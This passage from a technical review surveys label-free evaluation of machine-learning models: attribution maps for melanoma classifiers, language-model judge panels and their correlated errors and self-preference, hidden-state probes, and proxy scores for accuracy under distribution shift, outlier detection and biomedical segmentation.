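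In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation but without the class name, and had to choose the correct one. They were right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The explanations evidently contained some information, but much less than participants' confidence in them suggested. Participants also preferred a model with explanations to one without, unless the one without was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

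### Does attention to the lesion improve diagnosis?

The most favourable evidence comes from a setting where the background is a known source of error. In *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, Donde (2026) trained networks to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin. To focus the networks on the lesion, he made masked copies of some photographs, replacing everything outside the lesion with white. He trained one network first on masked images and then on ordinary ones. He made another by further training the baseline network on a mix of 75 per cent ordinary and 25 per cent masked images.

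Donde then sorted the maps for 40 images by eye. Besides Grad-CAM, he used Sobol' and RISE, two methods that alter parts of an image and record the effect on the prediction. Each cell in the table gives the number of maps fully on the lesion, then the number entirely off it. The remaining maps were partly on it. The last column gives F1 for melanoma diagnoses.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Sobol' | RISE | F1 |
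|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4, 17 | 13, 4 | 15, 11 | 0.743 |
| Masked images first | 9, 15 | 15, 4 | 9, 8 | 0.734 |
| Mixture | 8, 17 | 22, 1 | 19, 8 | 0.780 |

The mixture increased both F1 and the number of maps that fell entirely on the lesion, whichever method produced the maps. This supports the idea that relying on the lesion helps, and training on masked images is a plausible way to make a model do so.

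But the evidence is limited. One person sorted the maps, and the baseline's maps missed the lesion between 4 and 17 times out of 40, depending on which of the three methods produced them. The network trained first on masked images had more Grad-CAM and Sobol' maps fully on the lesion than the baseline, but a slightly lower F1. Networks trained in the same way as the best one, but on mixtures with 50 and 90 per cent ordinary images, had F1 scores of only 0.673 and 0.663. Donde didn't examine their maps, so we don't know whether these networks also relied more on the lesion.

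The results also suggest that a network can miss a melanoma even when its map is on the lesion. The best network's Sobol' maps were fully on the lesion for 15 of the 20 melanomas and partly on it for the other five, but the network found only 72 per cent of the melanomas in the validation data. If the 20 images are typical, it missed five or six of them, although all 20 maps overlapped the lesion. Donde also shows the opposite case, in which the baseline network classified a melanoma correctly although its Grad-CAM map lay almost entirely off the lesion.

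### When focus is informative

Focus is most informative when the evaluator knows which region of an image can contain valid evidence and is concerned about errors caused by relying on anything outside it. The evaluator should then measure the share of the attribution inside that region, not entropy or the Gini coefficient. To compare networks, the evaluator should also use the same attribution method, the same images and layers of the same resolution. The method should pass the randomisation tests, and the developers must not have trained the networks to produce attractive maps.

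Attribution outside the region can still come from either a shortcut in the network or an error in the map. In ordinary photographs, for example, some birds appear mostly among trees, and a network may use the trees to identify them. Domeniconi and colleagues removed this ambiguity by pasting six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The networks were about 99 per cent accurate, and the background couldn't help them because every class had the same mix of backgrounds. Any attribution to the background was therefore an error in the map.

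An evaluator can test whether a network relies on the background by changing it and checking whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. This test requires no class labels, but like the boxes around birds, it can't reveal errors that a network makes while using the right part of the image.

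## How are language models graded without an answer key?

Language models answer in free text, which makes correctness harder to define. Two good summaries of a news story may share no sentences, and an answer to a medical question may name the right drug but leave out an important warning. The label is usually a person's rating of the answer, a person's choice between two answers, or a reference answer written in advance. Software can compare an answer's wording with the reference, but *MILE-RefHumEval* (Srun, Rastin and colleagues, 2026) objects that such comparisons handle nuances of meaning poorly.

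Evaluators often replace human graders with another language model, called a judge. The judge receives the question, one or two answers and a list of criteria, and returns a score or a preference. Srun and colleagues gave seven models 80 questions with two answers each and asked which answer was better, or whether they were equally good. The models' majority vote matched the human label on 51 questions, as did a single GPT model playing several roles in a discussion. When the seven models read one another's verdicts in turn, the number of matches fell to between 43 and 49, depending on which model went first.

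### Models that write, answer and mark the test

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, let models write the questions as well:

1. The evaluator describes the task in a sentence, such as assessing interactions between drugs.
2. A "teacher" model lists the ways in which questions should vary, such as the severity of the interaction and the patient's condition. It also writes the marking criteria, and then questions with reference answers that cover the different combinations.
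3. The candidate models answer every question.
4. Judges from different companies score each answer, and the software rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.
5. The software averages the scores, giving more weight to some judges and questions than to others.

The final score of model m is

score of m = Σᵢ dᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ sₘᵢⱼ,

where sₘᵢⱼ is judge j's score for the model's answer to question i, and both sets of weights add up to 1. A judge's weight wⱼ is proportional to its average agreement with the rest of the panel. A question's weight dᵢ is proportional to the variance of the candidates' scores on it, so a question that every candidate answers equally well drops out. This helps with ranking, but it means that the final score is no longer an estimate of average performance on the task.

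Only some of the reported correlations compare the panel with anything outside it:

| Reported figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | Scores of 573 answers with labels, on public science questions |
| 0.95 | Ranking of 13 models with their labelled accuracy, on public questions |
| 0.24 to 0.25 | Scores of 900 summaries and pieces of code with their similarity to a reference |
| 0.70 | Two judges with each other |
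| 0.67, 0.74, 0.93, 1.00 | Rankings by ever larger panels with the ranking by the full panel |

The last value of 1.00 compares the full panel with itself, so it could not have been lower.

The 0.86 correlation with real labels is no evidence that a panel helps, because the three judges gave identical results on every answer and each alone also scored 0.86. Apartsin and Aperstein regard this agreement as independent convergence on the truth, but it also means that whenever one judge disagreed with the labels, the other two did so in the same way.

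The 0.95 result is better evidence for the weights, because equal weights gave 0.88. Weighting only the questions gave 0.94, and weighting only the judges gave 0.92. The 13 candidates ranged from GPT-4o to a model with about one billion parameters, so they were easier to rank than models of similar ability would be.

The correlations are much lower on open-ended tasks, which are the reason for using judges. The best single judge had a correlation of 0.31, higher than the panel's, and the worst had a correlation of -0.04. Without labels, an evaluator wouldn't know which judge was best, so the panel is still the safer choice. The correlations may also be low partly because the reference scores penalise good summaries for using unexpected words.

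The questions the teacher wrote have no outside labels. One published example asks about a pregnant woman taking oral contraceptives. All three judges ranked the candidates the same way on the drug questions, but their agreement can't show whether the questions made sense.

Weighting judges by agreement protects well against isolated bad judges. Apartsin and Aperstein added three bad judges to a panel of four. One gave random scores, one gave constant scores and one tended to prefer worse answers. The correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126 with equal weights, but only to 0.228 with agreement weights. But when five judges with the same systematic error were combined with four good ones, the five received all the weight and the ranking was reversed.

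The method can fail even when the good judges outnumber the bad ones, contrary to the paper's conclusion that it fails only when the bad judges are in the majority. Suppose four good judges have correlations of 0.2 with each other, three flawed judges have correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the two groups are uncorrelated. A good judge's average correlation with the other six is 3 × 0.2 / 6 = 0.1, and a flawed judge's is 2 × 0.9 / 6 = 0.3. Weights proportional to these averages give the three flawed judges 0.9/1.3, or 69 per cent, of the total weight.

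### Estimating judges and models together

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the judges' reliability and the candidates' quality in a single statistical model. Their data are choices between two answers. If models i and j have qualities sᵢ and sⱼ, then

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γₖ (sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

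The number γₖ measures how strongly judge k responds to a difference in quality. In one experiment, the estimates ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. If two candidates differ in quality by 1, the judge with the highest γ prefers the better one 97 per cent of the time, and the judge with the lowest γ prefers it 51 per cent of the time. Setting every γ to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into a ranking.

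The method searches for the qualities and γs that make the observed choices most probable. Doubling every quality and halving every γ would leave the probabilities unchanged, so Xu and colleagues require the qualities to add up to 0 and the γs to multiply to 1. Reversing the sign of every quality and every γ would also change nothing. They therefore assume that all the γs are positive, much as the method for three classifiers requires assuming that each does better than chance.

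The estimated quality is whatever the judges' preferences have in common. If they all prefer longer answers, the estimate will partly measure length, and the judge most influenced by length may get the highest γ. Xu and colleagues warn that γ does not measure objective correctness.

When ten judges compared 20 chatbots, the method's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. The method also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4's estimated quality (0.728) was almost the same as that of the next model, Claude-v1 (0.725), and both confidence intervals ran from about 0.51 to 0.94.

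Another test used six weak judges and two strong ones. The rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.92 using estimated γs and 0.83 using equal γs. But the reference ranking was the judge-aware method's own result on the complete data, which favors that method.

In simulations where judges differed in reliability, rankings that treated them as equal relied on biased estimates, and the confidence intervals narrowed around those estimates as the number of comparisons grew. The judge-aware model avoided this, but the simulated judges made independent errors. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

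### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models in one collection of benchmark results and 71 in another, called HELM. For each pair of models, it measured how often they gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On questions with four options, two models that chose evenly and independently among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

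Two related Llama models on HELM gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87 per cent, although the companies have announced no connection. Those two models both failed on about 22 per cent of all the questions. These pairs are extreme, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, in general, errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models with shared characteristics. This is awkward for anyone assembling a panel of judges, since the most accurate models are the obvious choice.

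*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 failed the same 160 questions. On one of these they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. Some of these failures may be mistakes in the answer key, but without labels, the models' answers can't show which ones.

Some pairs of models share far more errors than others, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong, it counts those where both give the same wrong answer. For four pairs of models on difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2 to 47 per cent.

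For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r).

As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, so adding similar judges soon stops helping. Two 2026 papers, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), measured the correlation using labels. The last column applies the limit to their figures:

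| Paper | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Limit for endless judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

All nine judges were correct on 290 of about 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. They were therefore wrong on 15 per cent of the items where they were either all correct or all wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

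Consensus scores therefore look more certain than they are. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored errors that the judges shared. The dependence between judges' errors was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. This finding weakens the main safeguard of Apartsin and Aperstein, who rely on judges from different companies to make independent errors. The remedy in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* requires a small set of trusted examples to estimate which errors the judges share.

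### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge that scores its own answers highly may be biased, or the answers may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments of them. If the judge gives its answers an average of 8 points and the gold judgments average 7, the bias is 1 point, regardless of how the judge scores other models.

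Without gold judgments, researchers can only compare a judge with other judges. On Arena Hard, a set of user requests, *UDA* (2025) reports that models' biases in judging their own answers ranged from -38 to +90 per cent relative to the other judges, so some models underrate their own answers. On the paper's own dataset, the range was -21 to +56 per cent. If the other judges share a bias, these figures are off by that amount.

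*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar comparison to medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and it favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. The judges weren't shown who had written the answers, so hiding the names doesn't remove the bias. Revealing them reduced it by only about 8 per cent, and removing the marking criteria didn't reduce it.

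CoEval can leave out judges from the same company as the candidate. Apartsin and Aperstein say that a model never scores its own family, but GPT-4o mini was both a judge and a candidate on their custom tasks. They report that leaving out such scores changed none of the rankings they checked. Excluding judges by company can't remove all favouritism, however. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them, and similar models can come from different companies.

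### Asking the same model again

An evaluator can also test whether a model gives consistent answers. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the share of samples that give the most common answer serves as its confidence. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one answer, and then computes the entropy of the groups.

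Suppose ten samples name the capital of Australia as Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The self-consistency is 0.6, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.3 bits.

Without the grouping, six differently worded versions of "Canberra" would count as six different answers, and the model would look much less certain than it is.

Suppose another model has wrongly learned that Australia's capital is Sydney and gives that answer in all ten samples. Its self-consistency is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0, the best possible values. Both methods detect errors that vary between samples, but not an error that the model repeats. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection and adds that repeated sampling multiplies the computation required.

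### Searching the hidden states for truth

A model may contain information about whether an answer is correct that doesn't appear in its text. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2023), looks for this information in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token:

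1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no".
2. Record the hidden state for each statement, and subtract the average state of all the "yes" or all the "no" statements, so that the word itself doesn't give the answer away.
3. Train a simple linear probe to turn the two states into probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the statements are true, by minimising

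loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The loss is calculated without labels. Its first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that features other than truth can satisfy this loss. Suppose each question includes a professor's opinion, and the professor is wrong half the time. A probe that assigns probability 1 to the professor's answer and 0 to the other has a loss of exactly 0, and so does a perfect truth probe. An evaluator would therefore need labels to tell which probe training had produced.

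Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, address a narrower problem: the wording of a request can disturb a probe. They measure the probe's success by AUROC, another name for the AUC used for the skin-lesion models. Here it compares the scores of correct and wrong answers, and guessing gives 0.5, as before.

They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and fitted a linear probe to the hidden state just before the reply. Its AUROC was 0.815. When they asked instead whether the answer was *incorrect*, the same probe fell to 0.650. To repair it, they compared hidden states for the same question and answer under different instructions. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically about eight. If the columns of E are these directions and w is the probe, the corrected probe is

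w′ = (I − EEᵀ) w,

which removes the part of w that lies along them. The corrected probe reached 0.802 on the negated question, close to the 0.805 of a probe fitted directly to that question. On a task of recognising safe responses, the correction raised AUROC under negation from 0.480 to 0.891.

The full method needs labels to fit the main probe w, although the directions in E require none. Jang and colleagues also fitted a probe to the models' yes-or-no verdicts, which needs no benchmark labels. When a model gave conflicting verdicts on the ordinary and negated questions, the corrected probe still predicted its ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. This probe is useful for finding out whether a model judges an answer correct, but if the model mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, the probe would learn the same mistake.

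### Circe

Miao and colleagues combine internal signals with confidence to score a single answer. The models they study process text in a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the result. Circe computes three quantities:

- Component interaction consistency is high when attention changes the output of a block's feed-forward step in a direction similar to the attention updates one to four blocks earlier.
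- Representation geometry compares how far the hidden state moves between blocks with how sharply it turns.
- Likelihood confidence is 1 / (1 + the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities). For the three-token answer with an average of 0.34, it would be 0.75.

The final score is a weighted average of these, with the first two rescaled. Miao and colleagues chose the weights using correct answers for a fifth of the questions in each benchmark. The weight of component interaction consistency was 0.07 for reasoning and 0.76 for general knowledge, so an evaluator with an unfamiliar task and no labels wouldn't know which weights to use.

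The average AUROC across five open models and six benchmarks was 0.72, compared with 0.60 for likelihood confidence alone. Asking a model how likely its own answer was to be true did worse than guessing, with averages between 0.45 and 0.49 in the four subject areas.

Miao and colleagues also compared Circe with two supervised probes, ITI and MIND, and with two label-free scores based on the path of the hidden states, CoE-R and CoE-C. These are the AUROCs for one model, Llama 3 8B:

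| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, supervised | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MIND, supervised | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| CoE-R | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| CoE-C | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Circe | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Supervised probes can probably work well near their training data but transfer badly, so the table doesn't show that labels are useless for training them. ITI was trained on ready-made answers to TruthfulQA questions and MIND on Wikipedia text, so neither had training answers like those in the test. Circe's weights, by contrast, came from labelled questions in the same benchmarks for at least three of the four columns. Jang and colleagues' probe, trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question, reached 0.815, although on a somewhat different set of models and tasks.

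None of these values is close to what grading requires. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off sorts about 66 per cent of a balanced set correctly at an AUROC of 0.72, and about 56 per cent at 0.58, the best result for either supervised probe. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so even a high value doesn't measure how many answers are right.

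Miao and colleagues report that when the cut-off is low enough to accept 95 per cent of the correct answers, Circe also accepts, on average, 64 per cent of the wrong answers in mathematics and 86 per cent in general knowledge. If a model got 60 of 100 mathematics questions right, Circe would accept 57 correct answers and about 26 wrong ones. The share of correct answers would rise from 60 per cent before grading to 69 per cent among those accepted. With the general-knowledge figures, it would rise only to about 62 per cent.

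## How closely do these proxies track accuracy measured with labels?

Testing a proxy requires the labels that the proxy is meant to replace. Researchers therefore use datasets that already have labels:

1. Hide the labels of the target data.
2. Compute the proxy from the inputs and the network, plus labelled source data if the method needs them.
3. Reveal the labels and measure the true accuracy.
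4. Repeat this for many datasets or many networks, and compare the proxy values with the accuracies.

The result covers only the datasets and networks tested. A hospital that applies the same proxy to its own unlabelled scans has to assume that the proxy tracks accuracy on those scans as it did on the benchmark.

### Choosing a measure of success

A proxy whose estimates are always 10 points too high has a correlation of 1 with accuracy and an estimation error of 10 points.

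Many papers report R², which does not show whether a correlation is positive or negative and can depend on a few extreme cases. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples in which R² and rank correlation differ. One uses the dispersion score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space.

| Score and target data | R² | Rank correlation | Reason for the difference |
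|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo, Office-Home photographs | 0.912 | 0.475 | A few networks are less than 40% accurate |
| MDE, PACS paintings | 0.881 | -0.911 | The score falls as accuracy rises |
| Dispersion score, Office-Home product images | 0.475 | 0.793 | The relation is orderly but not a straight line |

MDE correlated negatively with accuracy on 23 of the 29 datasets in the benchmark and positively on the other six. A reversed score is still useful if the evaluator knows it is reversed, but an evaluator using MDE would sometimes get the direction wrong.

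Rank correlation can also be high when the network a proxy ranks first is a bad choice. If a proxy ranks 100 networks perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first, the rank correlation is still 0.94. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) therefore uses a weighted rank correlation, in which networks with high scores or high accuracies count for more. In one of its examples, the entropy of the predictions had an ordinary rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy but a weighted one of only 0.25, because networks with accuracies from 40 to 70 per cent all had about the same score.

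### What can inflate a correlation

A wide range of difficulty makes almost any proxy look good. If one fits a straight line from proxy to accuracy,

R² = 1 − (typical error of the line / spread of the true accuracies)²,

where both quantities are standard deviations. Suppose the typical error is 5 points. If the test sets range from clean to heavily corrupted and their accuracies have a spread of 20 points, R² is 0.94. If the test sets are ordinary new collections with a spread of 6 points, the same error gives an R² of 0.31. An evaluator who wants to know whether accuracy has fallen from 88 to 83 per cent is in the second situation.

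Using synthetic shifts for both tuning and testing can also inflate a correlation. Many methods fit their line on source images corrupted by software, and researchers then test it on other images with the same kinds of corruption. Like MDE, the dispersion score predicts accuracy much less well on new artistic styles than on corrupted images. Xie and colleagues found that its average R² was 0.97 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.34 on PACS and 0.07 on DomainNet. A line may not fit even new corruptions. When Xie and colleagues fitted lines on the standard ImageNet corruptions and applied them to ten different ones, the results for average confidence and the dispersion score followed a separate trend.

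Pooling architectures can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Here are six invented networks:

| Generation | Accuracies | Proxy values |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 60, 62, 64 | 50, 49, 48 |
| Newer | 80, 82, 84 | 72, 71, 70 |

The Pearson correlation across all six networks is 0.97, although the proxy ranks the networks within each generation in reverse order of accuracy. It only separates old networks from new ones, which a buyer could do from their release dates. Pooling architectures can also lower a correlation if the proxy's scale differs between them for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Yu and colleagues note that several earlier papers computed correlations within one architecture and mostly got values above 0.95. Their own study pools architectures because a real collection of models usually contains several.

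A rank correlation computed from very few datasets can be high by chance. For microscope images of cells, Xie and colleagues report 36 rank correlations, for 12 methods and three networks. Thirty-four are exactly 1 and the other two are 0.5, as one would expect if each came from only three datasets. Because they report absolute values, a random ordering of three datasets would score 1 a third of the time.

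### Confidence and dispersity on both tasks

Deng and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores under one protocol, testing how well each estimates accuracy and ranks networks. For estimation, they evaluated each of 11 networks on many datasets, most of them artificially corrupted. For ranking, they compared many networks, including 180 published ImageNet networks and 90 models trained on images with text, on the same dataset.

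The table gives six of the scores. Class transport distance (CTD) measures how far the frequencies of the predicted classes are from equal. Confidence optimal transport (COT) makes the same comparison with the full softmax probabilities, so it also reflects confidence. The first column of figures gives the average R² over four groups of datasets, and the others give average rank correlations.

| Score | One network, many datasets | Many networks, ImageNet variants | Many networks, CIFAR-10 variants | Many networks, tissue, wildlife and DomainNet |
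|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| ATC | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| MaNo | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CTD | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| COT | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The nuclear norm has the best record overall. If the accuracies in the first column had a standard deviation of 20 points, its R² of 0.98 would mean a typical error of 2.8 points, compared with 6.9 points for an R² of 0.88. Deng and colleagues slightly overstate how consistently scores combining confidence and dispersity beat the others. ATC, which uses only confidence, was marginally better at ranking ImageNet networks, and CTD, which uses only dispersity, was better at ranking CIFAR-10 networks.

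Some proxies track accuracy much less closely in particular cases than they do on average. For a ConvNeXt tested on corrupted ImageNet images, R² was 0.54 for average confidence, 0.41 for ATC and 0.39 for MaNo, but 0.97 for the nuclear norm. When the task was to rank networks on very noisy CIFAR-10 images, the correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for ATC and 0.94 for the nuclear norm.

Average confidence becomes the better proxy when some classes are much rarer than others. Deng and colleagues made versions of the corrupted ImageNet data with different levels of class imbalance. Average confidence tracked accuracy at every level, but the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class had fewer than 40 per cent as many images as the most common one.

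The people who proposed the nuclear norm ran this study, and Xie and colleagues, who report favourable results for MaNo, also invented it. The figures may still be correct, but inventors choose which networks and datasets to test, and a different choice can change the results greatly.

### The same scores on another collection of networks

Yu and colleagues observed in their 2024 survey that few papers had compared different families of methods or stated which shifts a method could handle. *ODP-Bench*, which shares several authors with the survey, compares methods from different families. There, Yu and colleagues tested ten existing methods, none of them their own, by how well each ranked networks on 29 datasets, using 1,444 networks in total.

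Some of the datasets also appear in Deng and colleagues' study, so the table compares the two sets of rank correlations. "Inventors" means the networks used by the nuclear norm's inventors, and "independent" means those in *ODP-Bench*.

| Target data | Nuclear norm, inventors | Nuclear norm, independent | ATC, inventors | ATC, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
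| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The nuclear norm did much worse on the independent collection for five of the six datasets. On ImageNetV2, Yu and colleagues used 109 networks from the Torchvision library, while the nuclear norm's inventors used networks from a different library and included models trained on text. The wildlife results also use different measures of performance. Whatever the cause, a high correlation in one collection of networks appears to be weak evidence of a high correlation in another.

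ATC was more stable, perhaps because it uses each network's accuracy on labelled source data to set the threshold. Networks that do well on ImageNet usually do well on ImageNetV2 too, so source accuracy alone might rank them almost as well as ATC does. Neither study includes source accuracy among its scores, so it is unclear how much ATC improves on it.

Counting the datasets on which each method's rank correlation exceeded 0.7 gives a rough comparison of the families:

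| Method | Signal | Datasets above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement between networks | 20 of 29 |
| ATC | Confidence | 19 of 29 |
| COT with a threshold | Confidence and class frequencies | 18 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Same answer for altered copies of an image | 15 of 27 |
| Nuclear norm | Confidence and dispersity | 7 of 29 |
| Dispersion score | Features | 7 of 29 |
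| MaNo | Confidence | 4 of 29 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts, but their results include exceptions to both claims. Nine of the ten methods exceeded 0.7 on each of the two corrupted CIFAR datasets, but only four did so on corrupted ImageNet and two on a smaller version of it. Nine also exceeded 0.7 on NICO++, where the shift is a natural change of background. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because it is close to pure covariate shift.

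The proxies did poorly on clinical images. On tissue slides from a new hospital, only COT (0.80) and the dispersion score (0.75) had correlations with accuracy above 0.7, and agreement-on-the-line had a correlation of -0.64. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the dispersion score reached 0.78, but ATC had a correlation of 0.05 and agreement-on-the-line -0.53. A hospital that followed agreement-on-the-line in either case would tend to choose the worse networks. The CheXpert figures are less certain than a sample of 30 networks would suggest, because the networks are five training runs for each of six combinations of architecture and pretraining. The correlations may mostly reflect differences between these six groups.

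For CheXpert and two other datasets, Yu and colleagues used the subgroup on which networks usually do worst as the target data. One of the datasets is CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. The training photographs show mostly blond women and dark-haired men, while the target photographs show mostly blond men. Networks that have learned to associate blond hair with women can misclassify these men with high confidence. When the researchers tested five of the methods on single categories without such a shortcut, the methods no longer failed.

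COT had a correlation of -0.92 on CelebA. An additional problem is that, in this benchmark, COT compares the predicted class frequencies with those in the source data. If nearly everyone in the target photographs is blond, a perfect network labels nearly everyone blond, so its predicted frequencies are far from the source frequencies. A network that misses half of the blond men may be closer to the source frequencies and get a better score.

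### Choosing between adapted networks

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled source data and unlabelled target data to improve its accuracy on the target. Without target labels, the developer has to choose the training settings and decide when to stop. Musgrave and colleagues tested eight scores for this purpose, in 35 variants, on a million snapshots of networks from ten adaptation methods and 31 pairs of source and target data.

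The baseline, accuracy on the source data, had the highest average weighted correlation for six of the ten adaptation methods. ClassAMI, which groups the networks' features into clusters and measures how well these match the predicted classes, was highest for three, and the nuclear norm was highest for one. ClassAMI and the nuclear norm were among the scores that Musgrave and colleagues had themselves proposed for this task.

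Even choosing by the best score for each adaptation method gave accuracy that was, on average, 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than choosing by target labels. The gap was largest, at 3.3 points or more, for the six methods where source accuracy was the best score.

The reason is clearest on 12 pairs of image styles from DomainNet, where Musgrave and colleagues found that source accuracy ranked most snapshots correctly but put the unadapted network first. For all six of those methods, it therefore selected networks that were no more accurate on the target than before adaptation. For example, one method could raise accuracy on clip art from 56.4 to 62.2 per cent after training on sketches, but source accuracy selected networks with 56.4 per cent.

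The new scores could fail more badly. ClassAMI was, on average, the best score for an adaptation method called IM. But when IM was adapting a model from plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, choosing snapshots with ClassAMI gave an accuracy of 22.0 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent before adaptation and 63.2 per cent when choosing with labels.

### Choosing an outlier detector

Outlier detection looks for unusual cases, such as fraudulent payments, and often has no labels even for training. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven strategies for selecting a detector on 39 datasets. For each dataset, each strategy was used to pick one of 297 detectors, made from eight algorithms with different settings.

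The two baselines were a detector picked at random and an isolation forest with random settings. Isolation forest was the best algorithm in the collection. It scores each case by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

| Strategies | Significantly better than a random detector | Significantly better than an isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| Three designed for choosing outlier detectors | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
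| Four based on agreement between detectors | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

One of the three purpose-built strategies splits a detector's scores into a high group and a low group, and ranks detectors higher when the groups are compact and far apart. Ma and colleagues made the split using the true number of outliers, which an evaluator without labels wouldn't know. Even with this information, the strategy can fail because a detector may separate the wrong cases as neatly as the right ones.

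The agreement strategies contained some information about which detectors were good, and a lack of significant differences over 39 datasets doesn't prove that they were exactly as good as the isolation forest. But they require training the whole collection of detectors, and there is little reason to do that if a single isolation forest works about as well.

### Ranking segmentation models

Biomedical segmentation models outline structures such as cell nuclei, and a laboratory can download many of them but may need weeks of expert work to label its own images. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, rank such models by how little their outlines change when the input or the features change slightly. Their simplest score is

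consistency = 1 − (pixels whose label changes / pixels marked as part of the structure before or after the change).

Suppose a model marks 100 pixels as a nucleus. After the researchers add noise to the image, it marks 90 of the same pixels and 10 new ones. The two outlines together cover 110 pixels, of which 20 have changed, so the consistency is 1 − 20/110, or 0.82. If the formula also counted the background in a 10,000-pixel image, the result would be 0.998, and most models would look almost equally good. The researchers average the consistency over several changes to each image, then take the median over all images as the final score.

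Talks and colleagues report that consistency correlated strongly with true performance on nuclei, cells and mitochondria, while methods derived from image classification did not rank segmentation models reliably. The baselines included the nuclear norm, the dispersion score and a score designed for choosing adapted networks. Consistency also ranked the entries in ToothFairy, a contest for segmenting three-dimensional dental scans, in the same order as their average overlap with the correct outlines.

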